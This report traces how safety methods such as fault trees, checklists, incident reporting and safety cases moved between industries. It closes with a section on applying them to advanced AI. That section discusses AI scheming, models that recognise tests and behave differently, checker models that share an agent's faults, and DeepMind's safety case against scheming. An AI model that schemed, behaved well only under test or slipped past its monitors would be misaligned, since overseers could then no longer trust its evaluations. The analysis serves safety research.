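Some of the dangers came from safety measures, as Perrow would expect. The Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the station. In 1968 a B-52 on this duty crashed nearby, carrying four hydrogen bombs. If one had exploded, commanders might have concluded that the Soviet Union had attacked the radar. Sagan also found that military units had played down or hidden mistakes to avoid blame, which made those mistakes harder to learn from. He judged that Perrow's theory explained the record better.

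La Porte replied in 1994 that Sagan had set up a straw man. La Porte said his group had described how some organisations manage to work so well, and had never claimed that good organisation guarantees safety. Perrow welcomed Sagan's book, including its emphasis on conflicting interests inside organisations.

The near misses can support either side. Reliability researchers can say that people caught every error in time, as the officer on the runway did, and Perrow's supporters can say that much of this was luck. Sagan's conclusion that the clean record proved very little is more secure. By the time he wrote, the United States had gone 48 years without an accidental nuclear explosion. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, that record rules out only an annual probability above about 6 per cent.

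### Which explanations fit the comparison cases

Onagawa and Fukushima are the best test of any explanation, because the two plants had similar reactors, the same regulator and the same tsunami. Perrow's theory can't explain the difference between them, since they were about equally complex and tightly coupled. It also poorly explains what happened to the warnings before Three Mile Island, including a memo in which Dunn had described the dangerous combination a year earlier. Perrow did not regard Challenger as a normal accident in his sense. His theory may well explain why some technologies have more accidents than others, but it explains little about which warnings people act on.

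Regulatory capture can't explain the difference between the two plants either, because both companies had the same regulator, though it may explain why nobody overruled TEPCO. Incentives explain the difference much better, because TEPCO had far more to lose by admitting the danger. But LeMessurier acted even though he had more to lose personally than TEPCO's executives did. And once we know what someone decided, we can find an incentive that fits almost any decision. We could say Sencer acted because he feared blame for deaths, but if he had waited, we could have said he feared blame for waste.

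Vaughan's account fits Challenger closely, with its years of worsening erosion and repeated waivers. It does not fit Fukushima, where TEPCO had no series of smaller floods to get used to. The features that the reliability school attributes to reliable organisations would distinguish the warnings that are heeded from those that are ignored only if someone measured these features in advance. Otherwise, it is too easy to decide after an accident that the organisation was unreliable.

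Turner's explanation best fits warnings that never reached the people at risk. Before the Three Mile Island accident, several people outside the plant knew about the misleading water level, but the operators did not. Hirai and LeMessurier, by contrast, understood the danger and had enough standing to change the design. Scattered information does not explain the failure at TEPCO, where Muto saw the 15.7-metre result himself, or the one at Chernobyl, since the reactor's chief designer knew about the control rods.

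Two conditions seem to matter most: that the person who understands the danger can act on it or reach someone who can, and that admitting the danger does not mean admitting that something the organisation has already built is unsafe. LeMessurier acted even though the second condition was not met, and the pattern rests on fewer than ten famous cases, so it could easily be wrong. A better test would start from warnings instead of accidents. Researchers could take every safety concern that staff at several companies filed in a given year, record who raised it, how many people it had to pass through to reach someone who could act, and what a response would have cost, and then follow every concern for a decade, whether or not an accident followed.

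## What happened when safety methods moved between industries

Industries often respond to accidents by borrowing a safety method from another industry. When a method works in one industry and fails in another, the difference may show what the method depended on. But the cause is hard to isolate, because the borrower usually changed several other things at the same time. The evidence is best for surgical checklists, where researchers counted deaths before and after hospitals adopted them. For most other methods, researchers have had to judge from accidents and inquiries.

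### Fault trees from missiles to reactors, and back to NASA

Bell Labs devised the fault tree to study the launch controls of Minuteman, an American nuclear missile. In a history of the method, Ericson (1999) credits H. Watson and A. Mearns with the idea and David Haasl of Boeing with recognising its wider value. Boeing then used fault trees to analyse the whole missile. *Fault Tree for Safety*, a Boeing guide for its engineers, reports that designers removed many hazards before they caused accidents, and that the Air Force rated Minuteman the safest missile of its kind. This is Boeing's account of its own work, and the absence of an accidental launch is weak evidence about how likely one was.

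The guide is more useful on what the method needs. It advises that the best data come from the operating histories of similar systems with the same or similar parts. Boeing had found it slow and difficult to put numbers on human performance, even with flight simulators. Boeing also thought a fault tree would reveal a design's weak points even if nobody calculated a probability.

Fault tree analysis moved to the nuclear industry easily. Starting in 1975, Haasl helped teach a course on it to more than 200 NRC staff and contractors. The data were harder to transfer. The Air Force had hundreds of nearly identical missiles, but American reactors differed from plant to plant, and Rasmussen's team had to take many failure rates from other industries. As Boeing's guide would suggest, fault trees were better at finding weak points, such as the pair of valves at Surry, than at giving a reliable estimate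 of total risk.

NASA tried numerical risk analysis on Apollo and gave it up after calculating a less than 5 per cent chance of success. *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) explains that the estimates were so pessimistic because the analysts did not know how often parts would fail, so they used a cautious failure rate for each part instead of a best estimate with a range.

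Cautious estimates of this kind compound when a system has many parts. Suppose a mission needs 100 parts to work and each has a 0.3 per cent chance of failing. The mission will succeed 74 per cent of the time. If the analyst cautiously enters 3 per cent for every part, the calculated chance of success drops to just under 5 per cent.

NASA could have corrected the inputs, but it abandoned the calculation and relied on lists of critical parts without probabilities. Such a list ranks a part that almost never fails, but would destroy the shuttle if it did, above a set of unreliable backups that tend to fail together. NASA's review of the shuttle after the Challenger accident raised the number of critical items from 2,369 to 4,686. NASA could not fix them all at once, and the list did not show which to fix first.

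NASA paid for a few small risk studies of the shuttle before 1986. In one, analysts found that solid-fuel boosters had failed in about one launch in 40. According to *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, NASA set this record aside and based its estimate on its own judgement, which put the risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

After Challenger, a National Research Council panel recommended numerical methods for deciding which parts to improve. Many people at NASA still resisted because they thought a full assessment would cost too much and distrusted probabilities that rested partly on judgement. But NASA had to fund an independent study before it could launch Galileo, a space probe that carried plutonium, and in 1995 it funded an assessment of a complete shuttle mission. The analysts applied a method that NASA had earlier abandoned, using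 a framework that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had developed.

The new studies found accident sequences the lists had missed. One study showed that adding a spare power unit could make the shuttle less safe, because each unit might leak hydrazine, a fuel that can catch fire or explode. Another, in the early 1990s, found that 15 per cent of the heat-shield tiles accounted for 85 per cent of the risk of losing a shuttle through tile failure. Part of that risk came from insulation that broke off the external fuel tank and hit the tiles.

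Paté-Cornell and Dillon pointed out in 2001 that one NASA centre managed the space shuttle's tank and another managed its tiles. Two years later, foam from the tank broke the edge of Columbia's wing. The foam hit a panel made of a different material from the tiles in the study, but the analysts had identified the general hazard about ten years earlier. They could show that the tank and the tiles were connected, but they had no authority over either system.

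Fault trees have since moved again, this time to offshore drilling. The US offshore drilling regulator hired NASA's Johnson Space Center to write a risk assessment guide for oil and gas companies (NASA, 2016).

### Checklists in the operating theatre

Pilots' checklists go back to 1935, when a prototype Boeing bomber crashed because its crew had taken off with the controls locked. In 2008 the World Health Organization published a similar list for surgery. The team stops before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room to check 19 items in all, including the patient's identity and the sponge count.

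Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested a surgical checklist at eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, and deaths fell by almost half (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, 2009). According to the Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009), four countries had already begun national checklist programmes when the results came out, and the senior author, Atul Gawande, said such checklists should be introduced without delay.

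Ontario's government then pressed all its hospitals to adopt a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before each hospital adopted one with three months afterwards, and found no significant improvement.

| | Eight hospitals, 2009 | 101 Ontario hospitals, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
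| Patients who died | 1.5% fell to 0.8% | 0.71% fell to 0.65% |
| Patients with complications | 11% fell to 7% | 3.86% fell to 3.82% |
| How the list arrived | Hospitals joined a research project | Provincial policy |
| Source of the data | Researchers following each patient | Administrative records |

Deaths in Ontario fell by about 8 per cent. This might be chance, as the figures are compatible with anything from a fall of almost a fifth to a very small rise. If the fall was real, it meant about 60 fewer deaths in three months. The study therefore does not show that checklists are useless, but it does rule out anything close to the halving that Haynes and colleagues had reported.

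One explanation is that the eight hospitals had more room to improve. Their complication rate at the start was nearly three times Ontario's, though they may also have counted complications more thoroughly. But one of the eight was in Toronto, so if Haynes was right that the list had a visible effect at every site, room to improve can't be the full explanation.

The designs also differed in ways that favour a larger effect in 2009. Neither study had a control group, so anything else that changed at the same time would look like an effect of the checklist. The hospitals in the 2009 study had joined an international project and researchers were watching them, so they were likely to change other practices as well.

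Both sides thought the explanation might lie in how staff used the checklist. In an editorial excerpted in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted the Ontario hospitals' claims that they used it almost every time. Urbach suggested in HospiMedica's *Surgical Checklists Less Effective Than Previously Assumed* that ordering hospitals to use a checklist may not work unless the staff believe in it.

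Later studies fit this explanation. In a Norwegian trial that Arvid Haugen and colleagues published in 2015, surgical departments introduced the checklist in random order, with training, and complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent. In South Carolina, deaths after surgery fell from about 3.4 to 2.8 per cent over three years at hospitals that completed a voluntary checklist programme, and rose slightly at the others. The South Carolina comparison is weaker evidence than the Norwegian trial, because hospitals that complete a voluntary programme may be better run anyway, but the trial covered only two hospitals.

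A checklist therefore probably prevents some harm when a team uses it properly. The Ontario study shows instead what a government can expect when it orders every hospital to adopt one. Examiners regularly test each airline crew in a simulator and watch them use the checklist, so airlines don't rely on pilots to report whether they used it. Hospitals that copied the checklist had nothing comparable.

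### Incident reports from cockpits and hospitals

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake in the same place. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had told TWA's. Similarly, news of the stuck valve at Davis-Besse did not reach other nuclear plants before the accident at Three Mile Island.

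The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a safety reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could take away their licences, so NASA began running the programme in 1976. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. Former pilots and air traffic controllers read the reports, sometimes call the sender for details, and alert whoever can correct the hazard.

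In 2000 a British government report, *An Organisation with a Memory*, presented aviation as a model for medicine. The National Health Service (NHS) opened a national reporting system three years later, and by the late 2010s it was receiving about two million reports a year. Just reading them, at ten minutes each, would have required about 200 full-time staff.

Carl Macrae, who had studied how airlines investigate incidents, argued in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that health care had copied the wrong part of the airlines' system. Hospitals encouraged staff to report as much as possible and treated a rising total as a sign of success. In airlines, a report prompts specialists to find out what happened, and the total matters much less. The NHS had built a system for collecting reports but lacked enough people to investigate them.

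Despite the large number of reports, the inspector general of the US health department estimated in 2012 that American hospitals' reporting systems captured only 14 per cent of the events that harmed patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. Staff often did not recognise that an event should be reported. Aviation's voluntary reports can't measure how often incidents happen either, but the NASA system that collects them was never meant to measure this.

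It is hard to say how many accidents the aviation system has prevented, because flying became safer for many reasons during the same decades. The case for it rests on individual hazards it revealed. In 2017 England added part of what had been missing by creating a Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, modelled on the independent body that investigates air accidents. The branch could examine only a few cases a year in depth.

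### Safety cases offshore and in the Royal Air Force

Late on 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas leaked and exploded, and the fire spread to the large pipelines that connected Piper Alpha to neighbouring platforms. The disaster killed 167 people.

Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. Offshore inspectors had mainly checked whether platforms complied with detailed rules. In 1990 Cullen recommended that each operator instead be required to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that it had found the major hazards and controlled them. Britain already required something similar of nuclear sites and large chemical plants. He also wanted to move regulation from the Department of Energy, which was also responsible for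 oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive. Under the new rules, a platform could operate only if that agency had accepted its safety case.

Britain has not had another platform disaster on that scale. But nobody can isolate the effect of the safety case, because companies also had to install emergency valves on pipelines and provide refuges from fire, and they came under a new regulator. The absence of another disaster is also weak evidence because there was only one before the change. The best argument for the reform is that it made companies look for dangers particular to each platform, which a general rule might miss.

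The Royal Air Force (RAF) had the opposite experience. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a large reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan just after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air duct. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who led an independent review, reported in 2009 that this safety case had been the best chance to find the flaw. The people who compiled it assumed from the start that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had been flying for more than 30 years, and they treated the work as paperwork to confirm that. BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified", but gave its customer, the Ministry of Defence, the impression that the work was finished. The ministry team that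 ordered the work accepted the safety case, and so did QinetiQ, the company hired as independent adviser.

The long record was also less relevant because the aircraft that burned was different from the one that entered service in 1969. The RAF had added the most dangerous section of duct around 1979 and the refuelling equipment in the 1980s. There had also been warnings, including a duct that burst on another Nimrod in 2004.

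The engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that the method itself is at fault, because people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Haddon-Cave, who took a milder view, proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", keeping them short, and having the people who operate the equipment write them. Leveson's objection is strong, but it applies to any assessment by someone who wants approval. The offshore system at least had an outside regulator that could reject a poor argument and stop production, while nobody in a similar position read the Nimrod's safety case.

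### Downer's explanation of safe airliners

Aviation looks like the best evidence that engineers can calculate the risk of a complex machine before anyone uses it. Under the FAA's standard, a failure that would destroy an airliner should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Manufacturers show on paper that a new design meets this standard, and the aircraft have been extremely safe in service. A passenger who took one random flight a day could expect to fly for about 19,000 years before the chance of dying in a crash reached one half. This record seems to suggest that the same method should work for reactors.

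Downer (2017) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that reliability calculations contribute little to aviation's safety record. To demonstrate a billion hours between failures, engineers would have to run one test system for 114,000 years. Instead, they test the parts for much shorter periods and multiply the results, assuming that backups fail independently and that the tests resemble real flight.

Neither assumption is safe. For example, regulators fire freshly killed birds from a cannon into a running engine to see whether it survives. They avoid frozen birds because those lose moisture, but specialists still argue about the number, type and speed of the birds. Birds also fly in flocks, so a strike on one engine makes a strike on another more likely. Such small doubts don't matter for most engineering, but they do when the claim is one failure in a billion hours.

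In Downer's view, regulators in practice judge a new airliner by how earlier ones performed. Manufacturers have refined the same basic design for about 70 years. They waited to use electronic flight controls and composite materials until military aircraft had flown with them for decades, even though both promised large fuel savings. Investigators find the cause of each crash, and the lesson still applies to the next aircraft because it is so similar. For instance, after two Comet airliners broke up in 1954, designers stopped giving cabin windows square corners, where the metal had cracked.

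Downer's test case is Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had a new wing shape, new alloys and an unusually high cruising altitude. It flew for 27 years with one fatal crash, but made only about 50,000 flights. Downer concludes that it was at least ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners.

One crash is weak evidence for that. If Concorde's true risk had been one crash in a million flights, it would still have had a 5 per cent chance of crashing at least once over its service life. Concorde's earlier tyre failures support Downer's case better than its crash rate does. French investigators counted 57 of them, six of which had led to punctured fuel tanks, and the fatal fire in July 2000 began with a burst tyre and a ruptured tank.

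The batteries of the Boeing 787 are a cleaner test, because they were new to airliners and Boeing had published no service record to rely on. Boeing calculated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013 two batteries overheated, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. At Boeing's rate, the chance of that was about one in 20,000. The calculation for this new part was wrong by a factor of about 200, but the rest of the safety system limited the harm. Nobody died, and the FAA grounded the fleet until Boeing had redesigned the battery installation.

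Downer and Ramana discuss the AP1000, an American reactor whose emergency cooling depends on gravity and evaporation. If normal cooling fails, valves open and a tank in the roof pours water over the steel containment for up to three days without electric pumps. Such a plant might have withstood the loss of power at Fukushima better. Westinghouse, its manufacturer, calculates one core melt in 2.4 million reactor-years. But the industry has decades of experience with pumps and far less with this arrangement, so by Downer's argument the AP1000's figures deserve less trust, even though the design looks safer on paper. A rule against changing designs would keep out improvements as well as mistakes.

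### The Boeing 737 MAX

Downer wrote before the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 189 people in Indonesia in October 2018 and 157 in Ethiopia in March 2019. The MAX was the latest version of an airliner in service since 1968, so by his account it should have been about as safe as its predecessors.

The exception was software called MCAS. Boeing had fitted larger engines, which changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions, and MCAS compensated by pushing the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the military tanker whose record Boeing had cited used two. If the one sensor was wrong, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds, so it did not class an MCAS failure as catastrophic, and the rules therefore did not require a second sensor.

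After the first crash, the FAA told pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing corrected the software. In December 2018, FAA staff estimated that the flaw, if uncorrected, would cause about 15 fatal crashes over the lifetime of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, assuming that one crew in 100 failed to cope with it.

Fifteen crashes over the fleet's lifetime would have been a terrible record, but the short-term risk it implied was small. If each aircraft flies for 30 years, 15 crashes amount to one in more than 9,000 aircraft-years. Fewer than 400 aircraft were in service, so at that rate the chance of another crash in the next 14 weeks was only about 1 per cent, yet the second crash came at the end of that period.

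The FAA may have been unlucky, but its estimate of crew error was almost certainly too low. MCAS is known to have misfired on three flights. Two crashed, and on the third an extra pilot in the cockpit helped save the aircraft. The crews faced false readings and several alarms at once. In the Halden simulator studies, analysts underestimated human error under these same conditions.

The MAX supports Downer's doubts about advance calculation but exposes a weakness in his alternative. He concedes that small changes sometimes prove fatal, but regulators have to decide beforehand which changes are small, and they can misjudge this just as they can misjudge a test or a probability. Boeing also had a commercial reason to present the MAX as familiar, since airlines wanted to avoid sending their pilots to simulators. Unless someone measures how far a design has changed before it flies, it is too easy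 to label it stable or a departure afterwards, based on whether it proved safe.

A committee of outside experts appointed by the US transport department reported in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and had helped to make American aviation extremely safe. The committee doubted that certifying the 737 MAX as a new aircraft would have made it safer. Defenders of the system argue that its rules were sound because they would have required a second sensor if Boeing had classified the hazard correctly.

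That reply is a good defense of the rules but gives little support for the numbers. Requiring manufacturers to list possible failures and add backups is useful even if nobody can verify the one-in-a-billion figure, and Downer's argument does not show otherwise. But Boeing's mistaken assumption about pilots was part of the certification process, and the FAA had accepted it. The safety record of airliners is good evidence that analysis, long service and investigation work in combination, but we can't infer from it how well the analysis would work alone.

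### Conditions that did not travel

| Method | Where it seemed to work | What was missing elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Fault trees with probabilities | Missiles with many similar parts | Failure records at reactors; at NASA, willingness to use them |
| Checklists | Airline cockpits | Regular tests of whether teams used them |
| Incident reports | Aviation | Enough specialists to investigate |
| Safety cases | British oil platforms | For the Nimrod, an outsider able to refuse approval |
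| Trust in an earlier design's record | Most new airliners | For the Nimrod and the MAX, a design that had not changed in ways that mattered |

Experience and stable designs matter most for estimating a probability, and a government can't create them by law. An industry with a few hundred varied machines will take decades to collect the data that airlines collect in months, and each major redesign makes some of the old data irrelevant.

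Governments can appoint independent investigators and give regulators power over a design, as Britain did after Piper Alpha. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes but can only recommend changes. The Federal Aviation Administration can order changes and ground every aircraft of a type. Keeping the two agencies separate lets investigators criticise the regulator as well as the manufacturer.

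Regulators do not always use the powers they have. China grounded the MAX the day after the Ethiopian crash, and most other countries followed within two days. The FAA, which had approved the aircraft and knew most about it, was among the last to act.

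## Applying reactor and aviation safety methods to advanced AI

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for advice on governing AI. She searched academic databases and the web for terms such as "arms control" and "IAEA" (the International Atomic Energy Agency), then checked the reference lists of what she found. Most of the works concern weapons and diplomacy, such as the secrecy around the first atomic bomb or whether AI needs an international inspectorate. She divides the works into four groups. Only one is about safety regulation within a country, and she cites seven works in it. Together, they recommend limits on acceptable risk, outside audits, incident reporting, and liability rules like those for reactors.

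Her selection favours the analogy because she excluded works that made no recommendation for AI. An author who studied the nuclear record and found no lessons for AI would probably not appear. The review is a good guide to what people propose, but not to how often the comparison is valid.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) compares how five industries model risk: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine probabilities with pass-or-fail tests. For example, an airliner must be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. Banks rely mostly on probabilities, while the US Navy's submarine safety programme does not accept probabilities for certification because nobody can verify them.

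Touzet and colleagues find that AI lacks the basis for either approach. It has too little failure history to estimate probabilities. Developers also build a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it fits its training data, rather than by assembling parts they understand, so there are no separate components to test and no blueprint from which to list the worst credible accidents. They conclude that the only acceptable probability for the gravest AI harms is zero, and they call for research into AI that developers can prove safe. No industry in their survey meets that standard. The engine test, for example, shows only that an aircraft survives one particular fault.

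Most of these authors work at SaferAI, a French non-profit whose staff also helped write several of the studies discussed below. Agreement among those studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be.

### Numerical risk thresholds

In the nuclear, aviation, food and pharmaceutical industries, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable. Özcan points out in *Establishing AI risk thresholds* that AI companies mostly govern themselves. Touzet and colleagues describe one proposal in which a developer would estimate the probability and size of the harm from a new system, and a regulator would compare the estimate with a limit set in advance.

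AI companies generally use capability thresholds instead. For instance, if a model does well enough on a test of hacking skill, the company adds safeguards. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) objects that a company using this system never measures the risk, so it can't tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough.

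A numerical limit on risk has to specify which accident it covers. Reactor regulators can use core damage, because a large release of radioactivity almost always starts with it and engineers can tell whether it has happened. The final harm from AI is easy enough to define. California's law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, uses more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But nobody has found an AI equivalent of core damage, an earlier event that must occur before nearly every catastrophe. A stolen model, a recipe for a pathogen and an AI agent that evades its overseers could each lead to disaster in a different way. A regulator could set a limit for each, but those limits together would cover only the routes to disaster that someone had thought of.

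### Nine risk models of AI-assisted cybercrime

PRA assumes that analysts can identify most of the ways a system might fail before it does. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) consider this a poor fit for general-purpose models, which people use in open-ended settings and which can fail in ways that hide the error. They describe a looser method, developed by Anna Wisakanto and others, that sorts likelihood and harm into broad bands. They call it "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto is a co-author of their paper. Broad bands can express uncertainty, but they can also hide mistakes.

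In the most developed published PRA for AI, Murray and colleagues built nine models of cybercrime, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. Each model estimates the expected annual loss in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes per year, the share of attacks that succeed, and the damage per successful attack.

In one of the nine, a moderately capable criminal group breaks into a small company, copies and locks its files, and demands a ransom. The analysts first estimated the losses if the group had no useful help from AI, using police data, security companies' reports and past cases. They divided the attack into steps from a standard catalogue, such as getting into the network and moving between machines. Every step has to succeed for the attack to work, so the probabilities multiply, as they do along one path of an event tree.

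They then asked nine security experts how AI would change the numbers. The experts looked at tasks from two benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems for AI. One has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and the other has 40 real software flaws. For each task, the experts assumed that criminals had an AI that could solve it and re-estimated the model's numbers. Each expert made 50 estimates with ranges, covering ten numbers at five levels of difficulty. The experts then discussed and revised their answers. A computer drew random values from the ranges many times to produce a distribution of losses, much as Rasmussen's team had done with failure rates.

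Nine models required thousands of estimates, so Murray and colleagues also had an AI, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five experts. With the best AI of October 2025, estimated losses rose in seven scenarios and fell in two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The decreases are at least partly an artefact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which removed the very high losses and lowered the average. In the small-company scenario, the human experts predicted a much larger increase than the simulated ones, sometimes more than ten times as large.

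Disagreements between experts grow quickly when the model multiplies their estimates. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 groups each make 50 attacks a year, 2 per cent of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $200,000, for an annual loss of $20 million. An expert who thinks AI raises each of the four numbers by half would predict about $101 million, and one who thinks it doubles each would predict $320 million. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They hope that publishing the numbers will show experts where they disagree, which is a reasonable aim and close to what the Reactor Safety Study did best.

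Cybercrime is also an unusually favourable case for PRA because attacks are common enough that analysts could compare a forecast with what happened a year or two later, even though victims often hide breaches and criminals don't publish their failures. Analysts have no comparable record for AI systems escaping their developers' control. Even for cybercrime, Murray and colleagues found no suitable benchmark for some steps in an attack, such as deceiving employees, and had to infer AI's usefulness there from its hacking skill.

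### How many trials would show that failure is rare

Developers can test AI much faster than anyone can accumulate reactor-years, and the arithmetic for a clean record is the same. If a model fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/n, so a clean record rules out failure rates above about 3/n at the 95 per cent confidence level.

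| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million |

Showing that a model's failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. That is feasible if each trial is a short conversation, but much harder if each is a day's work by an agent. Even that rate may be too high for a popular product, because a model that answered 100 million requests a day would fail 1,000 times a day.

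The calculation also assumes independent trials. Copies of one model share all its faults, so giving the same request to 1,000 copies is closer to one trial than to 1,000. Suppose a developer writes 300 scenarios and tests 1,000 wordings of each. If failure depends on the scenario and not on the wording, the developer has only 300 independent trials and can rule out only a failure rate above 1 in 100.

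Shared faults also weaken safeguards. Suppose an agent misbehaves in one task out of 1,000, and a second model checks its work and misses 1 per cent of the misbehaviour. If their errors are independent, misbehaviour goes unnoticed in one task out of 100,000. If the checker is a copy of the agent and misses half of the misbehaviour, the figure is one in 2,000. Two backup pumps with the same defect pose the same problem, but copies of a model are more alike than pumps from the same factory.

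Test requests must also resemble real ones. If the tests omit a kind of request that makes up 1 per cent of real use, and the model fails on 1 in 100 of those requests, its overall failure rate is at least 1 in 10,000, whatever the results of the 300,000 trials. Attackers make the mismatch worse because they search for whatever the developer missed. Touzet and colleagues add that an attacker learns from each failed attempt, so later attempts differ from earlier ones.

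Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested, as recent models often seem to, and behave differently because of it. Reactor engineers never had to worry that a valve would work only during inspections. Suppose a model recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in those. Only 30,000 of the 300,000 trials are then evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the limit rises to 1 in 10,000. The developer may not know which 30,000 they are. If the model recognises every test, more trials of the same kind won't help.

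These problems affect claims that failures are rare. Tests are still good at finding faults, because a single bad result can reveal something to fix. But if the developer changes the model to fix it, the result is a new system, and the earlier trials are weaker evidence about how it will behave.

### DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

A safety case lets a developer use evidence other than failure counts. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Traditional safety cases rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes modern AI as lacking all three.

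Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The safety case covers scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming even if it had bad goals. It did not try to prove that the model's goals were good, which nobody knows how to do.

The argument starts with the claim that a scheming AI would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans, and situational awareness, which is an understanding of what it is and how people are overseeing it. DeepMind used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

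Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on this safety case. They report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that it was clearer than most public justifications for releasing a model, but left out information they needed. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from one incident. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to release the model.

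The reviewers objected mainly to the first part of the argument, DeepMind's claim that ordinary oversight prevents people from causing severe harm unless they are extremely stealthy. They cited two accidents in response. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, causing losses of perhaps $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

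Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike cases were also both accidents, whereas DeepMind was writing about deliberate sabotage. But CrowdStrike is a good counterexample because it shows that a single change can do enormous damage once it has passed ordinary checks, so a saboteur in the right position might need to fool the checkers only once.

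The safety case will also not stay valid for long. It relies on the AI lacking situational awareness, which developers are working to increase because it makes an AI more useful. A reactor's safety case can become outdated too, but the reactor's owner is not usually trying to remove the property that makes it safe. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to say what evidence would invalidate its case.

Touzet and colleagues share Leveson's doubts about safety cases in general, and add that a developer can write a convincing one without listing the ways the system could fail. They want developers to model the risks first and use the results as evidence in the safety case.

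### Outside audits and incident reports

DeepMind's reviewers worked largely from published documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors also see a company's internal records, examine its unreleased models and interview its staff. It defines four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The second gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's word, and the paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not feasible yet.

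An audit requires access, qualified and independent auditors, and a standard to judge against. Companies or governments could provide the first two without any advance in the science of AI. Standards are harder because experts don't agree on what a good risk assessment contains. Brundage and colleagues also say that AI changes so quickly that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest that each finding state its assumptions and expire when these no longer hold. Some of them work for organisations that test or insure AI, which would benefit from more auditing, but they also admit that the top levels are out of reach, which makes the proposal more credible.

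Incident reporting is easier to apply to AI than methods that require known failure rates. AI companies can also store complete records of what a system did and then run it again in the same situation, which airline investigators can rarely do. Ortega, an author in Hatz's review, recommends that developers decide in advance which events they must report, so that they can't argue afterwards that a near miss did not count.

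Applying what people learn is harder. An airline can use a finding about one aircraft on hundreds of similar ones, but next year's AI model may have lost the old fault and gained new ones. Lessons about access controls, monitoring and staff decisions should last longer than lessons about one model's behaviour. Hospitals that copied aviation's reporting systems had too few investigators, and AI regulators could easily repeat that mistake.

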